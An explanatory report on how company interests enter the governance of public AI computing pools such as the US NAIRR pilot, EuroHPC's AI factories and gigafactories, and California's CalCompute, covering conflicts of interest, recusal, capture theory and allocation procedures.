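# Conflicts of interest when industry figures govern shared public AI infrastructure

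## What are public AI computing pools, and where do company interests enter them?

A public AI computing pool is a stock of processors, cloud credits and related services that a government programme shares among many users, most of them researchers and students. The processors are mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips used to train and run AI models. Teams apply for computing time instead of buying it, and the programme grants each successful team a stated amount, called an allocation.

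The United States has the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024 under the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research. NSF says more than 600 research projects and 6,000 students have used it so far. Some of its computing power comes from publicly funded supercomputer centres and some from companies. Microsoft, for instance, committed $20 million of credits on its Azure cloud as an in-kind contribution, meaning services instead of money.

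The case for pools is that many researchers and small firms cannot afford the machines. Lynne Parker, who co-chaired the task force that planned NAIRR, wrote in 2022 that progress at the frontier of AI often takes large amounts of computing power and data, which too often only large technology companies and well-resourced universities could get. A chemistry department at a small college cannot pay for tens of thousands of GPU-hours from its teaching budget. A twelve-person firm has much the same problem, and governments have begun to give such firms access to the pools. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial applicants may already qualify for the pilot. NSF wants the next phase to give start-ups and small businesses more ways to get access.

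### How a pool shares out its time

The NAIRR pilot's procedure is a fair guide to how this works. An applicant writes a proposal of at most three pages, with a scientific goal, a description of the team and an estimate of the computing time needed. The estimate matters a good deal. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) compares a weak one with a strong one. The weak request was for 72,000 GPU-hours (18,000 hours on machines with four GPUs each), and the applicants backed it with earlier experiments that had taken between 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours. In the strong request, the team had measured a single training run at about 500 GPU-hours, listed 200 runs, and asked for 50,000 GPU-hours plus 25,000 hours on another kind of chip.

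At least two reviewers then read each proposal. They consider whether it fits the programme's focus areas, the team is ready and experienced enough, the method is feasible, the work needs the pool, and the estimate is sound. ACCESS, an older American programme that allocates research computing, reviews larger requests more closely.

After review, each approved project is matched to a resource provider, the organisation that supplies the machines, credits or services. The people who do the matching may change the machine or reduce the allocation to fit what is available. The project team hears the outcome within three months and has a year to use its allocation. It reports on progress during the project and must publish its results openly.

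Most of this depends on human judgment. People choose the focus areas, pick the reviewers, and decide which of two good projects gets the newer chips.

### Processor-hours and published standards

Economists call a good *rival* when one person's use takes it away from others. Processor time is rival. The team with the 200 training runs wanted its 50,000 GPU-hours on Anvil, a machine at Purdue University with a section of 64 older A100 GPUs. The project would occupy all 64 day and night for nearly 33 days, or about 9 percent of the section's yearly capacity. Other teams would have to wait or go elsewhere.

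Donated credits are also rival, though less obviously. A company could probably serve one more user at modest cost, but it has promised a fixed sum. If one project uses $16,000 of a donor's credits in a year, the amount requested in another of Michael and Middelkoop's examples, $16,000 less is left for other projects.

A published technical standard, such as a format for exchanging data between devices, is a *non-rival* good, meaning that any number of manufacturers can follow it without leaving less for others. A biased standard can still do harm, for instance by steering everyone towards one firm's patents, but everyone gets the same text. When computing time is allocated with bias, the harm falls on the team next in the queue, which will usually never learn why it lost.

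### Five roles

People from companies take part in a public AI computing pool as directors, officials or advisers, donors, suppliers, and applicants. To illustrate each role, suppose a science ministry sets up a non-profit body with a nine-member board to run 2,000 GPUs.

One board seat goes to the research head of a chip maker. As a director, she votes on next year's priorities but never chooses between projects. One proposed priority is a type of model that runs very fast on her company's chips. Her employer would benefit if the board adopted it, even though the board isn't discussing any contract or applicant.

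Meanwhile, the ministry has borrowed an engineer from a cloud company for two years to draft the rules on who may apply. He is an *official* during that time, but he has kept his shares in the company and can return to his old job. An outside *adviser* would be in a similar position.

The same cloud company is a *donor*, offering the pool $10 million in credits that work only on its own service. Students will train on that service and laboratories will build their software around it, and some of them will become paying customers when the credits run out.

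A *supplier* sells or lends machines to the pool. In the invented pool, a server firm's staff help with matching, so they can read a proposal from a start-up whose product would compete with theirs. A similar concern arises in practice. The NAIRR Pilot's 2024 instructions told applicants to leave out proprietary information because staff from a number of participating sites would review the requests.

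Last, the *applicant* is a robotics start-up that asks for 50,000 GPU-hours. One of the nine directors owns a tenth of the start-up, so it is a connected applicant, meaning one in which a board member, reviewer or donor has a financial, employment or personal stake.

One firm can easily hold several of these roles, since only a few companies make suitable chips or run very large clouds, and many of the people who know how to run a big cluster work for them or used to. Three AI chip makers, Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova, already hold more than one. All three appear in Michael and Middelkoop's list of private contributors to the NAIRR pilot, and their hardware is also installed in the federally supported test facility at Argonne National Laboratory. In the invented pool, the chip maker with the board seat might also donate machines and fund a university laboratory that applies for time. If its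 research head recused herself from the decision on the laboratory's application, she could still vote on the pool's priorities.

Keeping company people out altogether would deprive the pools of equipment and knowledge that a ministry lacks. NSF describes NAIRR as filling a gap that neither government nor industry could fill alone.

### Conflict of interest, bias and corruption

The chip maker's research head has a conflict of interest, though she has done nothing wrong by taking her seat. The standard analysis of such conflicts comes from medicine. Dennis Thompson's *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993) separated a person's primary interest, which comes from their professional duty, from secondary interests such as money. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a 2009 chapter by an expert committee of the National Academies, builds on Thompson's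 work. It defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about the primary one. For someone who helps run a pool, the primary interest is getting computing time to the projects that best meet the criteria. The secondary interest may be a salary, a shareholding or a friend's laboratory, and there is usually nothing shameful about it.

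On this definition, a person has a conflict of interest whether or not it ever influences them. People with conflicts tend to reply that they are honest, or that others should judge them by their decisions. The committee answered the first reply by saying that outsiders can rarely establish anyone's motives and that a serious attempt would be intrusive. It answered the second by saying that most people affected by a decision cannot assess it, that those who can may do so too late, and that many decisions are close calls with reasonable arguments on either side. This last point is the strongest one for computing time, because when two proposals both meet the criteria and there is room for only one, a reviewer can defend either choice.

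For government, the reference text is the guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2003), a body of mostly rich countries. They define a conflict of interest in similar terms, as one between a public duty and private interests that could improperly influence how an official performs it. They add a category of *apparent* conflict, where a private interest looks able to influence the official but is not. The National Academies committee thought such contrasts confusing, because they suggest that a conflict is not real until somebody gives in to it. The committee seems right in the case of a computing pool, because a rejected applicant sees only who sat on the board and who got computing time.

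An OECD training example helps to distinguish a conflict of interest from the bias or corruption that may follow it. Anna, a municipal procurement officer, is evaluating bids for a large construction project, and one of the bidders has raised the possibility of a well-paid job once her contract ends. She has not accepted, and she is still evaluating the bids. Her situation is a conflict of interest, which the OECD's trainers insist is not corruption. If she then scores that bid higher than she otherwise would, that act is a biased decision, even if she sincerely believes the score is fair. Transparency International's *What is corruption?* gives the usual definition of corruption, "the abuse of entrusted power for private gain", and Anna would meet it by trading the score for the job. A reviewer who overrates a former colleague's proposal out of unconscious loyalty is biased, but it would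 be odd to call him corrupt.

Rule-writers mostly target conflicts of interest because these are visible beforehand, in a CV or a list of shareholdings. Their rules can be too strict. In an article summarised in the Harvard Ash Center's *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest*, Archon Fung and Thompson describe an education economist who could not work on federal student-loan policy because she, like tens of millions of Americans, still owed money on a student loan.

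The most common remedy is recusal, which means staying out of the discussion and the vote on a matter in which you have a stake. The US Office of Government Ethics has noted that officials now use the word loosely, sometimes for a mere intention to stay out. US law requires federal executive employees to actually stay out of any matter that would have a direct and predictable effect on their own finances, unless they have a waiver or an exemption, as the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* sets out. In the OECD guidelines, recusal can mean abstaining from the vote, leaving the discussion, or never receiving the papers, which differ greatly in strength. The OECD recommends recusal only for conflicts that seldom recur, but a director whose firm supplies a fifth of a pool's machines would have a conflict at nearly every meeting.

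### Capture

A conflict of interest involves one person or firm at one moment, while capture can affect a whole public body over years. Writers on capture nearly always cite George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture" does not occur in it. Stigler claimed that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can tax and compel, so an industry has reason to seek subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures that favour complementary products or hold back substitutes, and fixed prices from it.

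Stigler thought that industries usually prefer barriers to entry over cash subsidies, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. One of his examples was the leading American universities, which had won federal research money but had found no way to exclude other universities from it. A computing pool is a subsidy provided as machine time, so by Stigler's reasoning the firms inside it should care a great deal about the rules on who may apply. Firms also have reason to support public spending that complements their products. Airlines lobbied for public spending on airports, and a chip maker has a similar reason to favor public spending that trains students on its chips.

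Stigler's evidence did not fully support his claim. He studied the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s and found that states with longer average rail hauls allowed heavier trucks. Trucks competed less with railways over long distances, so this looked like railway influence. Carrigan and Coglianese repeat an objection from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter: those states may have had fewer people per square mile, which would make rail hauls longer and heavy trucks less dangerous. That would produce the same pattern without any railway influence.

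Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard of evidence for regulatory capture. An investigator must say what the public interest was in terms that someone could refute, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to cause an appreciable part of it. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still does good but less than it could.

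"Capture" usually describes regulators, and a computing pool regulates nobody, so the term needs a slightly broader meaning here. A pool is captured when its decisions persistently favour the interests of the companies it deals with over the public's. It is hard to require intent, since a board of well-meaning industry people could produce the same bias just by favouring the work they know best. But a company's gain doesn't prove capture, because a cloud company that gives credits to hundreds of laboratories will gain future customers even under an impartial board.

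### Why the evidence has to come from older bodies

Nobody yet knows how often company interests bias decisions in public computing pools. The pools are too new, and few have boards on which company representatives hold real power. Measuring bias would require several years of applications, both accepted and refused, with a record of who had a stake in each. Until those records exist, the absence of scandal and the presence of a chip maker's executive on the board are both weak evidence of whether companies have captured a pool.

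Older shared resources have a longer track record than AI computing pools. People from companies have long helped govern the bodies that hand out internet names and addresses, the committees that write technical standards, the networks and supercomputer centres that serve universities, and the boards that award public grants. Reviewing grants is the closest to allocating computing time, because money given to one project is unavailable to others and reviewers turn down good proposals for lack of funds. Internet addresses are also similar to processor-hours, since two networks cannot use the same public address at once. Standards committees ration nothing, but their history can show how firms shape a shared text in their own favour.

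## How much say do companies have in the US National AI Research Resource?

Companies have no formal vote in NAIRR. Federal agencies hold every seat on the two bodies that direct the pilot, and in September 2026 two university supercomputer centres won the contract to run the long-term version. But people from companies helped write the plan, donors' staff sit on the committee that matches approved projects to machines, and NSF depends on companies to keep donating.

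### Who drew up the plan

People from the cloud business were early supporters of a national AI research resource. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised the president and Congress until 2021, recommended creating one. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Its other members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Google Cloud and Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business. All four companies sell cloud computing. Research computing was, however, a small part of the commission's work.

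Congress then ordered a task force to work out the details. In 2021, NSF and the White House science office appointed twelve members, four each from government, universities and private organisations. The NAIRR Task Force's plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), would have cost $2.6 billion over six years.

Moore sat on this body too, as a vice president of Google Cloud. The other private members were Daniela Braga, who founded the AI training-data company Defined.ai; Oren Etzioni, who ran the non-profit Allen Institute for AI; and the computer engineer Mark Dean. When the pilot opened in January 2024, Google and the Allen Institute were among NSF's 25 private and non-profit partners.

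The university members had interests as well. Michael Norman was a professor at the University of California, San Diego, and Dan Stanzione was executive director of the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) in Austin. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reported that NSF awarded the operating contract to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which works with TACC. There is no reason to suspect wrongdoing. NSF opened the bidding more than two and a half years after the Task Force finished, any qualified organisation could compete, and both centres have long experience of running national computing systems. A planning group without such people would have known much less about its subject.

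Still, the Task Force wrote that universities must have an important role in setting up and managing NAIRR, and it recommended that the operator negotiate contracts with commercial clouds. Both recommendations are easy to defend on their merits, but each also suited the employer of at least one member. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is far from proof of capture, because nobody has shown that a different group would have recommended anything else.

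### A plan without a board of directors

In its May 2022 interim report, the Task Force proposed a board of directors. It dropped the board from the final plan because a board and a committee of agencies might give the operator conflicting instructions. Although the reason was administrative, the decision probably did more than any other to limit companies' formal power, because the board would have been the obvious place for industry seats.

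Under the final plan, a steering committee of senior agency officials would set strategy and approve suppliers. A programme office of eight to ten federal staff would sit below the committee, and most of the Task Force wanted NSF to house it. A non-government organisation, the *operating entity*, would run the pool from day to day. It would write the access rules, organise peer review and recommend which machines and services to add or retire. Universities, national laboratories and companies would supply the machines as resource providers.

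People from companies would take part mainly through four advisory boards, on science, technology, ethics and users' needs. The operating entity would choose each board's six to eight members after an open call, for three-year terms. Industry would be strongest on the technology board, which the Task Force wanted to represent industry and government, with some academics. Part of that board's job would be to advise on which tools to add to, or remove from, NAIRR's standard virtual machine, the ready-made software environment in which many users would start work. Vendors could therefore influence which vendors' tools new users saw first, though the operating entity could ignore the board's advice.

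The chapter on governance has one sentence about conflicts of interest: "Care should be taken to address potential conflicts of interest." The sentence appears in the passage on the advisory boards, and the chapter doesn't define a conflict or set rules on disclosure or recusal. It has more than a page on environmental sustainability. The omission matters little for the steering committee and the programme office, because federal law already bars their members from taking part in matters that affect their own finances. It matters more for the operating entity's staff and many of the outside advisers, who would not be federal employees.

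The operating entity's leaders would also have had 5 to 10 percent of the pool to allocate at their discretion, so that NAIRR could respond to emergencies such as the COVID-19 pandemic. At the planned $375 million a year for resources, that is roughly $19 million to $38 million of computing annually. A rule on connected applicants would matter most for these allocations, because the director could bypass the ordinary queue.

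Under the Task Force's plan, researchers at larger companies could use NAIRR only at limited levels and for work in the public interest. But the Task Force also suggested that companies could contribute tools, data, models or computing "in exchange for access to NAIRR resources". A large firm could then donate to get access that it could not get by applying. The Task Force modelled this on universities, which might add a campus cluster to the pool and receive extra time for their own researchers. That exchange is easier to accept because the pool is meant for university researchers.

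The Task Force attached a draft bill that would have exempted the advisory boards from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law under which committees that advise the government must have balanced membership and, in general, open meetings. Instead, the programme office would have had to publish each year the boards' members, their affiliations, the meeting dates and a summary of each board's recommendations. These disclosures would have shown which companies board members worked for, but not what each member argued for in meetings.

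The CREATE AI Act, which members of Congress introduced in 2023 and again in 2025, would write NAIRR into law using much of this design. The programme has developed without it. The pilot began under President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan then recommended an operations centre. NSF and its partner agencies have therefore been able to set NAIRR's rules through policy. This is quick, but it also lets them loosen rules on donors as easily as they can adopt them.

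### The operating contract

NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), a call for bids, sets out the terms for the actual operator. The award is worth up to $35 million over five years, or about $7 million a year. The Task Force had budgeted about $60 million a year for the same organisation.

American for-profit companies could bid, so a cloud company could in principle have won the contract, but NSF's other terms would have made it less useful to such a company. The operator receives no money to buy or run the main machines, or to hold the competitions that select and fund resources. NSF also barred bidders from offering to cover part of the cost themselves, which stops a rich company from winning the role by subsidising it. And it wanted the leadership team to come from one organisation, or two at most, which ruled out a consortium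 of suppliers.

Companies that donate organise their own *partner forum*, where they share practices and give "individual feedback" to NSF's programme office and to the operator. The word "individual" may be deliberate, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act generally covers groups that advise the government collectively. The forum has no power to decide anything, but it gives donors regular contact with the officials who set the terms for donating.

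Users also get a forum, which on paper is the more independent of the two bodies. The operator sets it up, but users elect its chair and board. Under the 2023 plan, the operator would have picked the members of the users' committee. The four advisory boards are no longer certain, since NSF says only that it may form an advisory board or pay for an outside evaluator. NSF itself will conduct a performance review at 24 months, before any renewal for another five years.

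When NSF announced the award, the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects and had more than 25 private-sector partners. The operator now has a conflict of interest that doesn't involve a company. January 2026 slides by Dahan and colleagues list GPU counts for most of the federally funded machines, about 3,500 GPUs in all. San Diego and TACC run 1,360 of these, roughly two-fifths, though this count treats old and new chips alike. Separate teams now manage reviews and allocations. The operator must submit a plan for that work within a year of the award, and any handover should be complete by the 24-month mark.

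The two centres could then be managing the queue for machines that include their own. Each centre has reason to want its machines busy, since heavy use helps it argue for the next one, and researchers on both campuses may also apply for time. Maytal Dahan of TACC, who presented those slides, worked on the pilot's coordination and web portal before she became one of the operator's leaders. Experience like hers is a good reason to choose a bidder, but it also means that the most qualified operators, from universities or companies, will nearly always have a stake in what they operate.

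### One proposal's path through the pilot

Suppose a university team wants to measure how often chatbots give dangerous advice about drug doses. It plans to test a commercial model from OpenAI, one of the pilot's donors, and several open models it can run itself on a government-funded machine. The project would suit the pilot, whose organisers cite benchmarking existing models for security and trust as an example of eligible work.

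Federal officials decide what sort of project the pilot favours before applicants write their proposals. According to the NAIRR Pilot's governance page, a programme office of agency representatives sets the policies on partners, allocations and awards. A steering committee from the agencies that contribute resources reviews its work. No company sits on either. The priorities have changed since the first call in 2024, which gave top priority to safe, secure and trustworthy AI. By September 2025 Michael and Middelkoop were showing applicants an updated list of six areas, which grouped interpretability, security and trust with scientific discovery. The change of president in between explains the shift better than pressure from donors would.

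The team's three-page request goes to at least two reviewers, along with the names, affiliations and roles of everyone involved, including students. In 2024, the NAIRR Pilot warned applicants that staff from participating sites would read their requests, but it did not distinguish government sites from companies. A donor's employee might therefore be a reviewer, although donors have no reserved place at this stage.

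Companies do have a role at the next stage, when proposals are matched to resources. Dahan and colleagues describe a matching committee with representatives from every resource provider. They list 14 private and non-profit contributors that were active in January 2026, so on a literal reading the committee would include people from all 14, as well as from the public centres. The committee considers only proposals that the reviewers have selected, so it cannot approve one they turned down. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a selected proposal may be matched to a different resource from the one it requested.

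Somebody from OpenAI could therefore learn of an unflattering test by the drug-advice team months before its publication, as could other companies on the committee. The representative might do nothing with the information. But the published outline of the procedure has no rule on whether a provider's representative may turn a project down, and a company presumably keeps some control over its own credits. Researchers who rely on those credits may also decide, without any pressure, to propose a gentler study.

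Applicants who ask only for government-funded resources can ask the committee to hide their applications from non-government partners. The team could use this option if it tested only the open models and not OpenAI's. The option protects a start-up that wants to hide its product idea from a cloud company, as long as a public machine meets its needs. It doesn't help people who want to study a donor's own system with that donor's credits, and they probably need the protection more.

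After the match, the team deals directly with the provider, which sets up the team's access within one to three weeks. A company that hosts the work will know how much of its service the team uses. The pilot's website lists each project's lead researcher, abstract and allocated resources, so outsiders can see which donors supplied which laboratories. They would also need the refused proposals to detect bias. The Task Force wanted the operator to keep data on those proposals in its evaluation records.

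Companies have the most say in a newer track called Deep Partnerships, in which they work closely with selected projects. Project areas, expectations, deadlines and review timetables vary by partnership. A laboratory gets help from the company's engineers as well as use of its machines, which may be worth much more than credits. But a company that collaborates on a project has a much larger stake in its results than one that only donates.

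The pilot's governance page, first instructions to applicants and FAQ do not mention conflicts of interest. The programme office has the authority to write a rule on them, and reviewers may have their own rules that the pilot does not publish there. Those pages and the slides offer applicants the invisibility option and warn them to leave out proprietary information, but both measures put the burden on the applicant. A rule could instead put the burden on the donor by keeping its representative out of discussions of projects on the donor's own products. This would be awkward to apply, because the representative is there to say whether the company can take the project on.

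### What the donors give, and what they can take back

The largest donations came from Nvidia, which promised $30 million worth of technology at the start of the pilot, and Microsoft, which promised $20 million in Azure credits. Together, these exceed what the operator will receive from NSF in five years. The donations are hard to compare fairly with the NSF funding, because donors value credits at their own prices and an idle processor costs a cloud company much less than those prices.

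Companies' donations to the pilot can run out or stop. By September 2025 the pilot's organisers had marked Nvidia's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as "on pause", and all three still had that label in January 2026. The donors may simply have supplied everything they promised. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, a copy of the 2024 call, warned that some resources might leave the pilot once projects had claimed all that their donors had promised. Even so, an applicant in early 2026 could no longer get credits from two of the three largest cloud companies.

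The Task Force had not intended the resource to depend so heavily on donations. In its plan, Congress would give the agencies $375 million a year to buy resources, and donations would be extra. Without a budget on that scale, the programme office has to recruit partners while also writing the policies that govern them, which gives its officials a reason to keep the terms agreeable. A company can benefit from this without sitting on any committee, so there would be no vote or recusal for critics to point to. NSF did fund a project to apply lessons from the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, an earlier case of donated computing, to the pilot's reviews and allocations.

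### Does the scheme subsidise large cloud firms?

The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two New York research organisations that study the social effects of technology, objected to the plan in a joint comment in 2021, while the Task Force was still at work. They argued that a few companies own most of the infrastructure such a pool would run on. Public money for wider access would therefore go to those companies and deepen researchers' dependence on them, even though the plan was presented as a way to reduce their dominance.

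The plan's text gives this some support. Of the $2.6 billion, $2.25 billion was for resource providers, and commercial clouds could compete to be among them. The draft bill went further and required NAIRR to include public cloud providers that offer "popular computational and storage services". Such a requirement favours providers that are already popular, and is what one would expect from Stigler's theory.

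Supporters of the plan can reply that researchers already depend on large companies. The Task Force described a drain of AI talent from universities to a few rich corporations, and a laboratory with no machines of its own must buy cloud time at full price or go without. The Task Force wanted the operator to negotiate discounts. It also wanted at least 18 suppliers once the pool was complete, including university centres and national laboratories, with no single award above $200 million. Each round of awards would total $750 million, so one award could take at most 27 percent. This answers the worry about concentration fairly well, though the cap applied to each award and not to a company's total.

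Events have weakened the objection in its original form. Congress did not fund the plan on the scale that the Task Force proposed, and in the pilot the large clouds have mostly given computing away. Federally funded computing capacity has also grown, with 1,360 GPUs of Nvidia's H100 generation on the January 2026 list. A team can train a moderate-sized model without using a commercial cloud. Nvidia still benefits, because it made nearly all of those GPUs and would have sold them to the public centres even if it had donated nothing.

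The argument about dependence is stronger for access to models. A university centre can buy GPUs, but it cannot buy a copy of the closed models that OpenAI and Anthropic let the pilot use. One applicant in Michael and Middelkoop's examples asked for a year of OpenAI tokens to run a data service with about a million users a month. When those tokens run out, the service will have to pay OpenAI, find another donor or rebuild its software around a different model.

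## Who sits on the boards of other public computing pools?

Companies have a more formal place in Europe's public computing pool than in NAIRR, though they still have no vote on its main board. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is an EU body in Luxembourg through which the EU and 35 countries buy supercomputers and share out time on them. Three associations of companies and research organisations belong to it as *private members*. In January 2026, EuroHPC also became responsible for selecting and part-funding *AI gigafactories*, very large computing facilities that industry-led consortia will run. California has planned a smaller pool, CalCompute, with a 14-seat planning body that cannot meet until the legislature funds it.

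| Pool | Who appoints | Seats for industry | Who decides allocations | Conflict-of-interest rule | Public record of awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC supercomputers and AI factories | The European Commission and each participating country appoint one board member each | No votes. Private members' chairs observe board meetings, and private members choose up to 6 of 12 members on two of three advisory groups | A committee of scientists ranks large requests and the board approves them; small industrial requests are first come, first served | The board must adopt and publish procedures for identifying and avoiding conflicts | The board publishes its decisions approving selected projects |
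| EU AI gigafactories | Each consortium organises its own management; the Commission and the paying countries fill a separate public body | Companies can own and run the facility | The consortium, except for the public share of time | "Enhanced" safeguards where a supplier belongs to the consortium | None yet, as the EU has not selected any consortium |
| CalCompute | The Secretary of Government Operations fills 8 seats; legislative leaders fill 6 | None reserved, but 4 seats are for technology and AI experts | Not settled | Not settled | None yet |

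### Seats by statute

California's SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, mainly regulates companies that build the most advanced AI models, but it also provides for the CalCompute consortium, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, a summary in an archive of AI laws. The text of the law, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, reserves four of the consortium's seats for universities and national laboratories, three for labour organisations, three for public-interest advocates such as ethicists and consumer groups, and four for experts in technology and AI.

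No seat is reserved for industry, but an engineer from a cloud company could fill one of the four expert seats. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, says the Secretary of Government Operations appoints both the academics and the experts. One official therefore chooses eight of the 14 members, so the consortium's balance depends heavily on that person.

The consortium must describe in detail, in its report to the legislature, any partnerships, contracts or licences it proposes with companies. This is more than the NAIRR plan required of its authors, but the requirement covers the pool's deals and not the members' own shareholdings.

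These rules are untested. Members would be unpaid, and the UC CalCompute Coalition notes that the consortium cannot form until the legislature funds it. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027, and the official register, State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, shows no filing. Because the consortium dissolves once it reports, its members would never allocate computing time. They could still write rules that suit an institution that later applies for it, and the coalition is already nominating candidates for all four groups. Similar questions will come up elsewhere in the United States, since NSF announced a $100 million programme of state and regional computing hubs in August 2026, with industry and philanthropy as partners.

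EuroHPC's founding law, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), reserves the seats on its governing board for governments. The Commission holds half the votes and must cast them as a block, and the participating countries share the other half. Changing who may use the EU's share of computing time, for example, requires the Commission's vote and at least half of the countries' votes. A company that wanted a favourable access rule would have to persuade both the Commission and many governments.

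The chairs of the private members attend board meetings as observers and may join the discussion. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025), a set of slides, lists the private members as part of the board, but under the regulation they cannot vote. The chairs are like directors who always abstain but stay in the room, which is one of the weaker forms of recusal. They hear what governments think about future purchases and access rules, and they can argue their members' case before a vote. The regulation requires them to maintain confidentiality and follow the board's rules on conflicts of interest.

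EuroHPC's board must adopt conflict-of-interest rules for everyone who serves on EuroHPC's bodies and advisory groups, and its published rules of procedure must include specific steps for identifying and avoiding conflicts. This is a firmer legal basis than NAIRR has, but the regulation leaves the content of the rules to the board. It does not specify how large a shareholding counts as a conflict, when an adviser must leave the room, or how long a former official must wait before joining a supplier.

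### Seats by contribution

Companies and their associations have more influence over the advice EuroHPC receives than over its decisions, and that influence depends partly on what they contribute. The private members and their member organisations make in-kind contributions to EuroHPC's activities. In return, they may appoint up to six of the 12 members of its Research and Innovation Advisory Group, "taking into account their commitments to the Joint Undertaking". The board appoints the rest.

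The private members also write the first draft of the research agenda. The draft goes to the advisory group, half of whose members they may have chosen, and then into a long-term programme that EuroHPC's advisory board consolidates. The executive director uses that programme to prepare the annual work plan, so the private members have helped to choose the topics before governments vote on the plan.

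This influence need not harm the public. Engineers at these firms know which technologies will be ready in five years, and one purpose of EuroHPC is to build up European suppliers. The private members also represent more than companies. ETP4HPC, the association for supercomputing technology, lists its people on an earlier research group, who include people from CINECA, an Italian supercomputing centre, and CEA, a French public research body, as well as an employee of the supercomputing firm ParTec. It lists people from the computer maker Bull and the chip designer SiPearl as observers.

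Bull also sells machines to EuroHPC. It has signed a contract to build a new AI supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, according to EuroHPC JU's *News*. The observer's seat is not evidence that Bull won the contract unfairly. The research group advises on research, while a separate Infrastructure Advisory Group advises on buying supercomputers. The governing board appoints all 12 members of the infrastructure group, which sensibly keeps the suppliers' associations from choosing the people who advise on purchases.

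The 2026 amendment weakens the division for quantum computers. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) created a Quantum Technologies Advisory Group, and private members may again appoint up to six of its 12 members. The group advises on research priorities and on the "acquisition, deployment and operation of quantum infrastructures", so associations with suppliers among their members can choose up to half of the people who advise on what to buy. EuroHPC JU (2026) reported that the governing board appointed the members of all three groups on 24 April 2026. The groups first met in June, and EuroHPC opened a tender for a quantum computer in Luxembourg in July.

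Governments also gain influence by contributing, and theirs includes votes. When EuroHPC's board chooses a supplier for a supercomputer, each country's share of the vote depends on how much it contributes to that machine. In-kind contributions count only if an independent expert or auditor has certified their value beforehand. EuroHPC does not offer companies votes on these terms, but the certification rule would suit any pool that rewards donors. Without it, a cloud company could gain more influence by quoting a higher list price for the same credits.

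### How EuroHPC shares out its time

EuroHPC controls between 35 and 50 percent of the computing time on the systems described in EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. The countries that help pay for the machines control most of the rest under their own rules. For the European share, an Access Resource Committee of scientists and engineers ranks the proposals in each call and recommends allocations, according to a EuroHPC statement reproduced in Cibeles' *EuroHPC JU to Enhance EuroHPC Supercomputers Access Platform*. The committee's bureau did not meet as a formally established body until 18 September 2026.

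The governing board then approves the selected projects for the largest types of request. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* includes one such decision from July 2026 and another from November. Private members do not vote at this stage, and the board normally has an expert ranking. A government that wanted to help a national company would have to depart from that ranking in front of the other governments.

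Companies are more likely to deal with EuroHPC as applicants for computing time. It may give up to 30 percent of that time to industrial innovation, and it runs AI factories, which combine supercomputers with training and technical help for AI developers. Small AI firms pay nothing and can get small and medium allocations on a first-come, first-served basis, while an expert panel judges requests for large ones.

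Allocating computing time first come, first served removes much of the room for favouritism, because no reviewer has to decide whether one start-up's idea is better than another's. It does favour firms that hear about the scheme early, which may well be those with friends in it. Reviewers do judge applications for the large allocations, where each award is worth the most and a panel member's tie to an applicant could do the most damage. Winners of certain European Innovation Council challenges, which fund young companies, get priority without further evaluation, so a conflict of interest in that earlier competition would carry over into the computing pool.

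EuroHPC's annual report must also break down the grant proposals it receives, and those it funds, by country and type of participant, so an outsider could work out whether small firms succeed less often than others. The breakdown does not have to identify applicants with ties to an adviser or a private member, so checking their success rate would mean matching names by hand.

### Control by whoever pays

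Companies can run the computing pool itself in the gigafactories. The Council's 2026 regulation lets the EU pay up to 17 percent of the cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure, and the participating countries must at least match that. If the EU pays the full 17 percent and the countries match it exactly, the consortium pays the other 66 percent and the running costs. The EU and the countries receive computing time in proportion to what they pay.

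The consortium manages the facility and controls the remaining time. A public body, with members from the Commission and the countries that contribute, must approve in advance any access deals with foreign entities that raise security or strategic concerns, major changes to the gigafactory's ownership or finances, and significant changes to its purpose. Ordinary decisions about which customers get time, and at what price, do not need this approval. A start-up that competes with one of the owners would therefore do better to apply for the public share. EuroHPC's governing board sets the conditions for the EU's part of that share, which is free for public bodies and for small firms' innovation work. The board must also step in if some types of user get far less time than their demand justifies.

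A company could have several roles in EuroHPC, much as the chip makers do in NAIRR. The regulation allows partners in a consortium to belong to the associations that are EuroHPC's private members. Such a company's association could help appoint EuroHPC's advisers and send its chair to observe board meetings, while the company bids in a competition that the board decides. The board must use independent experts and an accredited financial institution to evaluate bids. The board's own conflict rules determine whether a private member's chair has to leave when the board discusses a bid.

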